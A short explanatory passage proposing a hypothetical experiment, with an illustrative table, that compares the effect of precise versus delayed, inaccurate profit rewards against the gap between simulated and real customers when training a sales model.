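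A shop could provide a more direct test. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same simulated customers for the same number of episodes. One would receive the exact profit after each sale, and the other would receive a single, less accurate figure each quarter. They would then test both copies on simulated and real customers. Suppose the copies earned these shares of the best possible profit:

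| Rewards in training | Simulated customers | Real customers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, after each sale | 90% | 60% |
| Late and inaccurate | 70% | 45% |

Worse feedback lowers performance by 20 points with simulated customers, while moving to real customers lowers it by 30 points with exact feedback. In this example the simulator would be the larger problem, and the team should improve its imitation of customers before spending more on measuring profit. If the first row were 90% and 85% instead, the simulated customers would be good enough, and it would make more sense to work on the rewards.
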